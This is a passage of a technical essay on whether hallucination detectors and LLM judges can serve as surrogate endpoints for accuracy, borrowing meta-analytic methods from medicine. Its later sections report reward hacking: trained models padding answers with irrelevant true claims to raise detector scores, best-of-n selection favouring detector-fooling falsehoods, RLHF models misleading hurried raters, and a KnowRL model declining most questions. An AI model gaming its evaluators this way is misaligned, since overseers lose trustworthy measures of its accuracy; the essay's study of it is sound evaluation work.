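*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names did not prevent this, and revealing them reduced the gap slightly.

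Detector scores are usually absolute verdicts, however, and the results for absolute scores were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, although it ranked them more than two positions higher, so it may give low scores in general. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot establish which judges were right. The judges considered usefulness and completeness as well as accuracy.

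Some apparent self-preference may instead reflect the difficulty of the questions. A judge tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it may also struggle to recognise right answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, authorship could not explain its votes.

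They repeated four earlier studies in this way and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's. Most of the judges were older models choosing between two answers, so the study does not show that uncertainty caused GPT-5's result on code.

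The cause of the bias matters to a developer because it determines whether the bias cancels when two models are compared. If a judge misses errors on hard questions regardless of which model wrote the answer, and both models fail on the same questions, its specificity will be about the same for both. If the judge responds to a familiar style, the comparison is biased whenever only one model has that style. Two versions of the same model may be equally familiar to the judge, but the risk is greater when a developer switches to a model from the judge's family or trains a model on the judge's outputs.

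A judge unrelated to either model is the obvious choice. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### How reliable the reference labels are

Human labels also have a sensitivity and a specificity, so the same algebra applies to them. If fact-checkers make errors at the same rates on both models, the change measured from their labels will be smaller than the real change but in the same direction.

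Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how often they err. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge 200 answers to short factual questions, and the kappa was 0.799. For the real conversations that Ren and colleagues studied, it was 0.591. If labels split evenly between true and false, and annotators err independently and equally often, these figures correspond to individual error rates of about 5% and 12%. A majority vote of three would reduce the 12% to about 4%. These estimates are too low if the annotators share a misconception, because they will then agree on the wrong label.

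Human labels are not always better than automated ones. Wei and colleagues compared their detector SAFE with the crowd workers who had labelled about 16,000 claims for FActScore. The two agreed on 72% of the claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged that SAFE was right in 76 and the crowd workers in 19. If that sample is typical, the crowd workers were wrong on at least a fifth of all claims.

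The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crowd workers because they had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. The researchers also looked only at disagreements, so they could not find claims on which SAFE and the crowd workers made the same mistake.

A more serious problem arises when an intervention changes how often people accept wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained by a standard method to produce answers that people rate highly. People with limited time judged the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. Training did not make the answers more correct, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

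The specificity of the human labels fell by 24 points between the old and new models. If both models were right half the time and nothing else changed, the labels would show a 12-point gain in accuracy when accuracy had not changed. Labels from hurried raters are therefore a poor reference for a model that has learned to produce answers such raters approve. Raters are less likely to accept a persuasive error if they have more time or expertise, or if the questions have known answers.

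### When the detector and the labels share errors

A detector and a fact-checker may make their mistakes on different claims. The detector then usually looks a little worse than it is, because some of the fact-checker's errors count against it. If they make the same mistakes, the detector looks better than it is. In this invented case, both always accept true claims, and the same false claims fool them both:

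| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80 | 74 |
| False claims that both catch | 12 | 8 |
| False claims that fool both | 8 | 18 |
| Detector score | 88 | 92 |
| Accuracy according to fact-checkers | 88 | 92 |

The detector agrees with the labels on every claim, so a validation study would report a sensitivity and specificity of 100% for both models. Its actual specificity has fallen from 60% to 31%. Measured by either the score or the labels, accuracy has risen by 4 points, but actual accuracy has dropped by 6. Collecting more labels of the same kind, or using them to correct the score, would give the same wrong result.

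People and detectors may make the same errors when they rely on the same evidence or respond to the same features of the text. For example, an outdated web page or a common misconception can mislead both.

Janiak and colleagues documented a case where the feature was length. Researchers often validate detectors against automatic labels instead of human ones. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer by the longest sequence of words they share. An answer counts as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

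Some detectors also respond strongly to answer length. EigenScore's scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models tested. Such a detector can agree with the overlap labels on long answers without recognising any errors. Repeating sentences in one model's answers raised the measured AUC from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although this added no information.

They then replaced the overlap labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. On one set of questions, the AUC of perplexity, a detector based on how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. The AUC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

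GPT-4o-mini was a better but imperfect reference. In the sample of 200 answers, people agreed with 74% of its "wrong" verdicts, compared with 40% for the overlap labels. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures may be lower than usual. All the answers came from one model, so the sample cannot show whether GPT-4o-mini's error rates change between models.

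Even when measured against the better labels, answer length did about as well as the more elaborate detectors. For Mistral-7B, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variation in length did better than the average, with an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.747 for EigenScore. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is useful for flagging them. But it is a bad basis for judging a change to the model, because an instruction to answer briefly could improve the score without correcting any errors.

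Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, isolated the effect of shared evidence on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. They computed a score from the first 50 characters of the models' answers and validated it against an automatic label computed from the same 50 characters. The score predicted the real correctness of the answers no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.184 higher against the automatic label. When the score and the label both used 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. A study that reported only agreement with the automatic label would have made the useless 50-character score look best.

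A developer can look for shared errors by asking experts to check a sample of claims against evidence the detector does not use, such as primary documents or a specialist database. The sample should include claims that both the detector and the ordinary fact-checkers accepted, since these will include the false claims that both missed. It should also cover both models, because the comparison between them could be wrong if the new model makes more of these errors than the old one.

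## Whether score gains predict accuracy gains across many model changes

A developer who has labelled outputs from both the old and new models doesn't need the detector to judge that change. The detector saves work only if past changes show how to interpret its score on the next change before anyone labels the new outputs. Medicine gets this kind of evidence by comparing many trials.

### One pair of effects from each trial

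*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) set out what became the standard method. Researchers plot each randomised trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can estimate the likely effect on the true endpoint in a new trial from the surrogate effect alone.

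The calculation has two stages. The first estimates the two effects separately in each trial i, where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the control arm:

- surrogate = control average in trial i + αᵢZ + individual variation
- outcome = control average in trial i + βᵢZ + individual variation

The second stage treats the pairs (αᵢ, βᵢ) as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how they vary together. The trial-level R squared is

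R² = (covariance of α and β)² ÷ (variance of α × variance of β)

The trial-level R squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that a straight line through the surrogate effects accounts for. A value of 1 means the surrogate effect predicts the outcome effect exactly, and 0 means the line has no predictive value. A fuller version also predicts from the surrogate's average in the control arm. The individual-level R squared instead measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients who received the same treatment in the same trial.

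One trial supplies only one point, which many different lines could pass through. Using the relative effect, β ÷ α, means choosing the line that also passes through zero, but a single trial is not enough to justify that choice. It is also not enough to estimate how far from the line the next trial might fall.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. Four trials were too few data points, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre and got 50 units. The trial-level R squared was about 0.94. They then used only the larger trials to predict effects on the logarithm of survival time in the two smaller ones. The predicted effects were 0.17 and 0.10, and the measured effects were 0.14 and 0.03. The predictions were close but imprecise, and neither differed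 significantly from zero.

They also reanalysed the eye trial that had appeared to meet all four of Prentice's criteria. This time they measured vision on a continuous scale and compared effects across the trial's 36 centres. R squared was 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level. They judged both too low for vision at six months to replace vision at one year.

### A strong and a weak surrogate in breast cancer

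A surrogate can predict outcomes well among individual patients but fail to do so across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two surrogates in breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, meaning that no detectable cancer remains after drugs given before surgery. The other is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, in trials of drugs given after surgery for tumours with high levels of the protein HER2.

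| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Trials | 12 | 8 |
| Patients | 11,955 | 21,480 |
| Association among patients | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a relapse or other event, but treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably prevent these events. Disease-free survival did predict the effect on overall survival, although the figure of 0.85 excludes one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also gives results much sooner, because a fifth of these patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

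Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can fail across trials. Patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment, so the measures correlate among patients for reasons unrelated to the drugs. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, which can even out survival between the two arms.

For language models, question difficulty can have the same effect as the danger of the tumours. Answers to easy questions are more often true and may also get higher detector scores. Scores and truth would then be correlated across answers even if a change to the model affected the two independently.

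Some researchers objected that the analysis of complete response included only 12 trials of very different treatments, and argued that the association among patients was enough. Their criticism of the sample is reasonable, but a small analysis doesn't justify assuming that a relationship exists across trials. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but still asks for long-term results before full approval.

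A strong relationship can also weaken. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials gave an R squared of 0.98 for progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival. A later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients by then had more treatments available after their disease progressed, so survival depended less on the drug in the trial. The relationship between a detector's scores and accuracy could likewise change as the underlying models do, so comparisons of older models may be a poor guide to how well the scores track accuracy in newer ones.

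Strong correlations between surrogates and overall survival seem to be uncommon in cancer research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs. Only one of those studies found a strong correlation. Researchers also tend to be lenient in calling surrogates valid. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found 47 studies that declared this surrogate valid. Only 24 of them reported a trial-level R squared of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

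### Each model change as a trial

Schultzberg applies the same method to AI products, treating each prompt revision, retrieval change or model swap as a trial. Each change contributes a pair of effects, one on an automated evaluation and one on a user outcome, such as whether a support agent solved a customer's problem. An A/B test measures the effect on the user outcome by randomly giving users the old or the new version. To study truthfulness, a developer would replace the automated evaluation with detector scores and the user outcome with accuracy, measured with reference labels.

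Developers normally validate an evaluation by checking that it agrees with people about single outputs or ranks different models as people do. Neither check shows whether score gains from one kind of model change predict gains in the outcome. Schultzberg proves with two constructed cases that meeting the Prentice criterion doesn't show this either.

In one, the Prentice criterion holds exactly in every comparison, because the outcome depends on the intervention only through the surrogate. But the strength and direction of that dependence vary between interventions, and these four kinds are equally common:

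| Effect on the surrogate | Change in outcome per point of surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The outcome is equally likely to improve or get worse whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2, so the trial-level R squared is zero.

In this extreme case, a better surrogate score goes with worse outcomes half the time. If answers that pass a pass-or-fail detector are always more accurate than answers that fail, the Prentice criterion guarantees that accuracy moves in the same direction as the score, but the size of the change can still be unpredictable. Suppose passing answers are 50 points more accurate than failing ones in one comparison and 5 points more accurate in another. A 10-point rise in the score then corresponds to a 5-point gain in accuracy in the first comparison and a half-point gain in the second.

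In Schultzberg's other case, the effect on the surrogate equals the effect on the outcome in every comparison, so the R squared is 1. The Prentice criterion still fails in each one, because any one person's surrogate is only a noisy measurement of what the treatment did.

An imperfect detector with constant error rates fails the Prentice criterion, but its score always changes by the same fraction of the real change in accuracy. Trial-level surrogacy is therefore a fairer test of a detector than the Prentice criterion. Apart from sampling noise, only variation in the detector's error rates from one model change to the next can lower the trial-level R squared. Suppose the score normally changes by half the real change, and real accuracy effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If shifts in the error rates also move the score, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the R squared falls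 from 1 to 0.5.

### Removing noise from past comparisons

A developer can only estimate how a model change affects the score and accuracy, using a limited set of prompts for the score and a limited set of labels for accuracy. The errors in these estimates scatter the points on the plot more widely than the true effects would, so a good surrogate can look like a bad one.

Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent with 200 past changes. The true R squared is 0.6, and the effects, in percentage points, have these variances:

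| | True variance | Noise variance | Observed variance | Reliability (true ÷ observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the evaluation | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Effect on the outcome | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Independent noise inflates both variances but on average leaves the covariance, here about 0.465, unchanged. The observed R squared is therefore the true one multiplied by both reliabilities:

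0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A developer who saw an R squared of 0.24 might discard a useful evaluation, but the standard errors make it possible to correct for noise. The square of each comparison's standard error is its noise variance. Subtracting the average noise variances from the observed variances of 5 and 0.18 recovers the true variances of 4 and 0.09, and the R squared becomes 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

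In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected estimate was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still rough, with a typical error of about 0.17.

The correction can fail badly when the two measurements share their errors. This is a particular danger in studies of factuality, because people often label the same answers that the detector scores. If the new model happens to look better on those answers than it is overall, both effects are overestimated, which looks like evidence that one predicts the other. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the estimated R squared rose from about 0.6 to 0.98. A developer can avoid the problem by using different prompts for the scores and the labels, or by estimating the covariance of the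 errors from the paired answers and subtracting that as well.

Past records may also be incomplete. Suppose a developer labels only the changes that raised the score by more than average. This selection can make the relationship look stronger than it is, even though the narrower range would be expected to make it look weaker. Schultzberg gives an example in which the corrected R squared is 1 when the true value is 0.6. The selected changes vary so little that subtracting the noise gives an impossible result, which the standard repair turns into a perfect correlation. A more complex statistical model can correct for the selection if the developer knows the rule used to choose which changes to label.

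### How large a gain is large enough

A developer cannot tell from R squared whether to release a particular change, and researchers disagree about what counts as a high value. Buyse and colleagues rejected the eye-chart surrogate, which had an R squared of 0.69. Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues call any value above 0.5 "good" in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (2013).

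Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. Mauguen and colleagues calculated it for 17 comparisons of surgery with and without chemotherapy for lung cancer, where disease-free survival had a trial-level R squared of 0.92. They found a threshold hazard ratio of 0.88. To predict a benefit in overall survival, a new trial would therefore have to show that chemotherapy reduces the hazard of relapse or death by more than 12%, with the whole confidence interval beyond that point. When they predicted each trial's overall survival result from the other trials, all 17 results fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

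Schultzberg's version starts from the risk that a developer will accept of releasing a change that does not improve the outcome. It assumes that the true effects and the measurement errors are normally distributed. Write μ_S and μ_Y for the average true effects on the score and the outcome, V_S and V_Y for their variances, C for their covariance, and σ² for the noise variance of the new score measurement. If the measured gain is x, the effect on the outcome follows a normal distribution with

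- mean = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S), where b = C ÷ (V_S + σ²)
- variance v = V_Y − C² ÷ (V_S + σ²)

A larger measured gain raises the mean without changing the spread, so the chance of no improvement falls. That chance equals the accepted risk when the mean is z standard deviations above zero, where z is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. Solving for x gives the threshold:

threshold = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) ÷ b

For the support agent, μ_S is 0.5, μ_Y is 0.05, b is 0.093 and √v is 0.216. The upper threshold is 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) ÷ 0.093, or 2.94 points. Replacing z with −z gives a lower threshold of −3.02 points, below which a change has at most a 10% chance of helping. The developer releases changes above the upper threshold, drops those below the lower one and runs an A/B test on the rest. A developer using a hallucination detector would send the rest to human fact-checkers.

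A gain at the threshold of 2.94 points in the evaluation predicts an improvement of only 0.28 points in the outcome. Reaching the threshold limits the chance of no benefit, but the benefit may still be small.

A weaker relationship raises the threshold, and more changes need a test:

| True R² | Release above | Released | Dropped | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
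| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

So even a strong surrogate leaves most changes in this example undecided. More test prompts would help somewhat by reducing the standard error of the new score measurement. With an R squared of 0.6, halving that error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 2.36 points, while doubling it to 2 raises the threshold to 5.18.

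These thresholds also depend on knowing the averages and variances exactly. In practice, developers estimate them from past changes, and a small record can produce a threshold that is too low. Schultzberg simulated rules designed to keep the share of useless or harmful releases below 5%. The resulting rule exceeded this limit in 20% of simulated records with 100 past interventions and 6% of those with 400.

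The spread of the gap between score gain and accuracy gain matters as much as its average for predicting the effect of the next model change, so Hughes and colleagues recommend prediction intervals. Suppose that over 20 changes the gap averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Ignoring measurement noise, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would be about ±1.4 points, but the 95% prediction interval for the gap at the next change would be about ±6.4 points.

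### Which changes belong together

The method assumes that the next model change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls its strongest assumption. Mauguen and colleagues likewise warn against automatically extending their lung cancer results from chemotherapy to drugs that target specific mutations. The developer therefore has to define classes of model changes before looking at the results, because mixing classes can create a relationship between score gains and accuracy gains that exists in none of them.

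Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common classes of model changes. Changes in the first class add a search tool and raise both score and accuracy by 3 points on average. Changes in the second compress the model to make it cheaper and lower both by 3 points on average. Within each class, the effects on score and accuracy each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so the R squared is zero.

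Pooling the classes adds the variation between them. Each variance becomes 1 + 3² = 10 and the covariance becomes 3 × 3 = 9, so

pooled R² = 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81

The pooled figure reflects only that search tools help and compression hurts. A developer who used the detector to choose between two search tools would do no better than chance.

Schultzberg simulated this mistake with two classes of changes. R squared was 0.72 in one class, 0.02 in the other, and 0.27 when they were pooled. Schultzberg applied the pooled threshold, set for a 5% risk, to the class with almost no relationship. About a tenth of the changes were released, and 10.6% of those brought no benefit. The threshold calculated for that class alone was 13.5 points, which no change reached.

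Validating a detector on very different models is an extreme form of pooling. Suppose a collection runs from small old models to the best current ones, with accuracies that have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the detector's estimate of each model's accuracy is off by a different amount, typically 3 points, the R squared across the collection is 15² ÷ (15² + 3²) = 0.96. For successive versions of one model, suppose accuracy typically changes by 1 point and the error in the measured change is only 1.5 points, because the versions resemble each other. The R squared is then 1² ÷ (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31. It is lower because the accuracy differences are 15 times smaller, while the error is only halved.

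A developer can test whether classes belong together by fitting a separate line to each and comparing the slopes, or by predicting the effects of changes left out of the estimation. Neither test will reliably find a subgroup that nobody has thought to separate. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, an unidentified fifth of the changes in a class followed a weaker relationship. The estimated R squared was about right, at 0.34 against a true 0.33, but 26% of the released changes brought no benefit, when the method was supposed to keep that share to 10% or less.

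Narrow classes of model changes are safer but contain fewer past examples. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with new types of drug. As a compromise, *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* uses a model that lets the surrogate relationship vary between treatment classes without analysing each class separately. A developer with only a few changes in each class could do the same, though the result would depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions about how similar the classes are.

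### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

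Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so measurement noise could not have obscured much of the relationship, yet the corrected R squared was 0.023. The release threshold at a 10% risk was 134 points. Since the largest possible gain was 100, the procedure approved nothing and sent every change to an A/B test. Separate results for ten kinds of headline change were no better, but each kind had only 9 to 27 examples.

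The outcome was clicks rather than truth, so the result is not evidence about whether hallucination detectors work. Clarity was also an odd predictor of clicks, since a headline that leaves out its main point may attract more readers. The test does show that the procedure can avoid approving changes when it finds no useful relationship.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to study language models as stand-ins for human participants. The models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibration against human data closed the gap. Persson et al. warn that past data can support the assumptions behind this calibration, but that in general only human outcomes can verify the effect of a new intervention.

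### What evidence exists for factuality

Machine translation has a longer record of comparing automated scores with human judgments, because people have rated many competing systems. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) argues that a metric's most important job is to identify the better of two systems. It measures how well a metric does this as

accuracy = pairs in which the metric and people prefer the same system ÷ all pairs

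A metric can agree with people by chance when two systems are equally good, so the paper also calculates accuracy without the pairs of systems that people could not separate.

Those pairs matter a great deal. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) compared two metrics, BLEU and Prism, with human ratings of systems from a 2019 competition. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, while Prism uses a translation model and needs no human translation. "Clear" below means statistically significant.

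| | BLEU | Prism |
|---|---|---|
| **People found a clear difference (885 pairs)** | | |
| Metric clearly agreed | 768 | 778 |
| Metric clearly disagreed | 37 | 61 |
| Metric found no clear difference | 80 | 46 |
| **People found no clear difference (267 pairs)** | | |
| Metric found a clear difference | 197 | 229 |
| Metric found no clear difference | 70 | 38 |

Among pairs where people saw a clear difference, BLEU ranked 87% correctly and Prism 88%. But where people saw none, BLEU scores still differed clearly for 74% of the pairs and Prism scores for 86%. A developer who sees only the metric can't tell which group a pair belongs to. Of the 1,002 pairs that BLEU clearly separated, human ratings clearly agreed with BLEU on 77%. Some of the remaining differences may have been real but too small to show up in the human ratings.

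*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers among the translations used to test a metric often led to false confidence in it. The paper also developed a method that uses human judgments to set the minimum metric gain to accept. The method counts how often a given minimum accepts gains that people do not confirm and how often it rejects gains that they do confirm. This minimum resembles a surrogate threshold effect.

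The translation results are old and concern overall quality rather than truth. They also compare separate systems instead of successive changes to one system. Counting pairs overstates the evidence, because ten systems form 45 pairs, but the differences between one system and the other nine determine all the rest.

Studies of factuality cover far fewer systems than studies of translation, partly because checking claims takes much longer than rating a translation. Min and colleagues had human labels for three systems, which give only two independent differences. Godbole and Jia examined dialogue summaries from six systems, which give five. With five independent differences, an R squared above 0.77 would occur about one time in twenty even if score gains and accuracy gains were unrelated. Both studies are useful evidence about whether detectors can compare models, but neither is a trial-level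 validation, because the systems were not a series of changes from one intervention class.

Validating a hallucination detector at the trial level would require many model changes of the same kind, with reference labels for the old and new model each time. Schultzberg cites recent work that compares changes in a language-model judge's scores with changes in business results across deployed versions of a customer-support agent. The design is right, but business results don't show whether higher scores meant truer answers.

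## What happens when the model is trained on the detector score

A developer who trusts a detector to judge model changes can also train the model on the detector's score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. If the reward is a detector score, the model learns to write claims that the detector scores as true, including some that are false.

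Any earlier estimate of how scores relate to accuracy came from answers that nobody had optimised for the detector. False answers that the detector misses may have been rare in that sample and so hardly affected the estimate, but training on the score can make them common.

### Picking the best of many answers

Selection has the same effect in a weaker form. Suppose a model's answers to factual questions are of three kinds:

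| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 0.80 |
| Plainly false | 25% | 0.30 |
| False, but fools the detector | 5% | 0.95 |

The detector looks useful here. A random true answer outscores a random false one 83% of the time, and 93% of the answers that score 0.80 or more are true. Now the developer samples n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score:

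| n | Average score | True | False, but fools the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 84% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 81% | 19% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 4% | 96% |

Choosing between two answers improves accuracy because it removes most of the plainly false ones. With more candidates, accuracy soon falls while the score keeps rising, which is the surrogate paradox again. Selecting from n candidates can make a kind of answer at most n times as common, since it only picks from what the model already writes. Training has no such limit, and a model could learn to write only the third kind, scoring 0.95 with every answer false.

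Developers also select on the detector score when they try many versions of a system and release the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions have accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the detector's score for each version has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the released version scores 3.4 points above the typical version but is only 1.0 point more accurate.

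Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, as the true endpoint, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They fitted these curves:

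- picking the best of n answers: true reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The study was about preferences rather than truth, and it used a model in place of human judges.

A detector that looks up evidence should be harder to exploit, because the trained model can't change what a web search finds. But training can still change which claims the model makes, and later studies found that the model can learn to make claims that pass easily.

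### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with a faster version of VeriScore. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 prompts, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each as the target. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts with this reward:

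reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This slightly favours longer answers, since one supported claim out of one earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant.

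Chen and colleagues added the third term because of results from early experiments. When a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore scored this answer highly on both precision and detail.

They tested the terms separately. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

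| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
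| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the model trained on it had padded its answers with general statements that were true but not very relevant. A developer who looked only at VeriScore's output would have chosen this model. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50%, with precision 1.6 points lower than under the reward for precision alone.

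The study had no human validation, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They used different language models for training and evaluation, but in both stages they extracted claims by VeriScore's method and checked them against web search results. The win rate also came from a language model's judgments. So the main version's gain of 23.1 points is in the detector score, and the study doesn't show how much of it reflects a gain in accuracy.

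The paper gives cost as the reason, citing Min and colleagues' estimate that checking one response costs $4. At that price, checking 100 responses from each of two models would cost $800, though longer responses would cost more.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which models rewarded with FActScore consistently gained precision but lost recall. Their own reward includes a checklist of verified facts that the original model can state, so the model being trained loses reward if it leaves them out.

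### Five methods on one benchmark

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. The original papers had used different models, data and measures, so their results were not comparable. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same tests, using VeriScore for long answers and GPT-4o to grade short ones against known answers.

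| Method | Precision, biographies | Supported claims per biography | Precision, general requests | Right answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 17.0% |

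TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. None of the gains in the table is statistically significant. Two became significant when the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims. One was FAITH's gain in precision on biographies, which averaged less than one claim each. The other was the rise in FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342. That rise was no longer significant when the researchers increased K, the number of claims needed for full recall, from 20 to 23.

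KnowRL trains a model with a reward of +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of 3p − 1, so declining gives a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. In four training runs that departed from the published recipe, the model came to decline at least 97% of the questions. This did not happen in a run that followed the recipe more closely. But the model KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10% before training. Its reported accuracy, which leaves out declined questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

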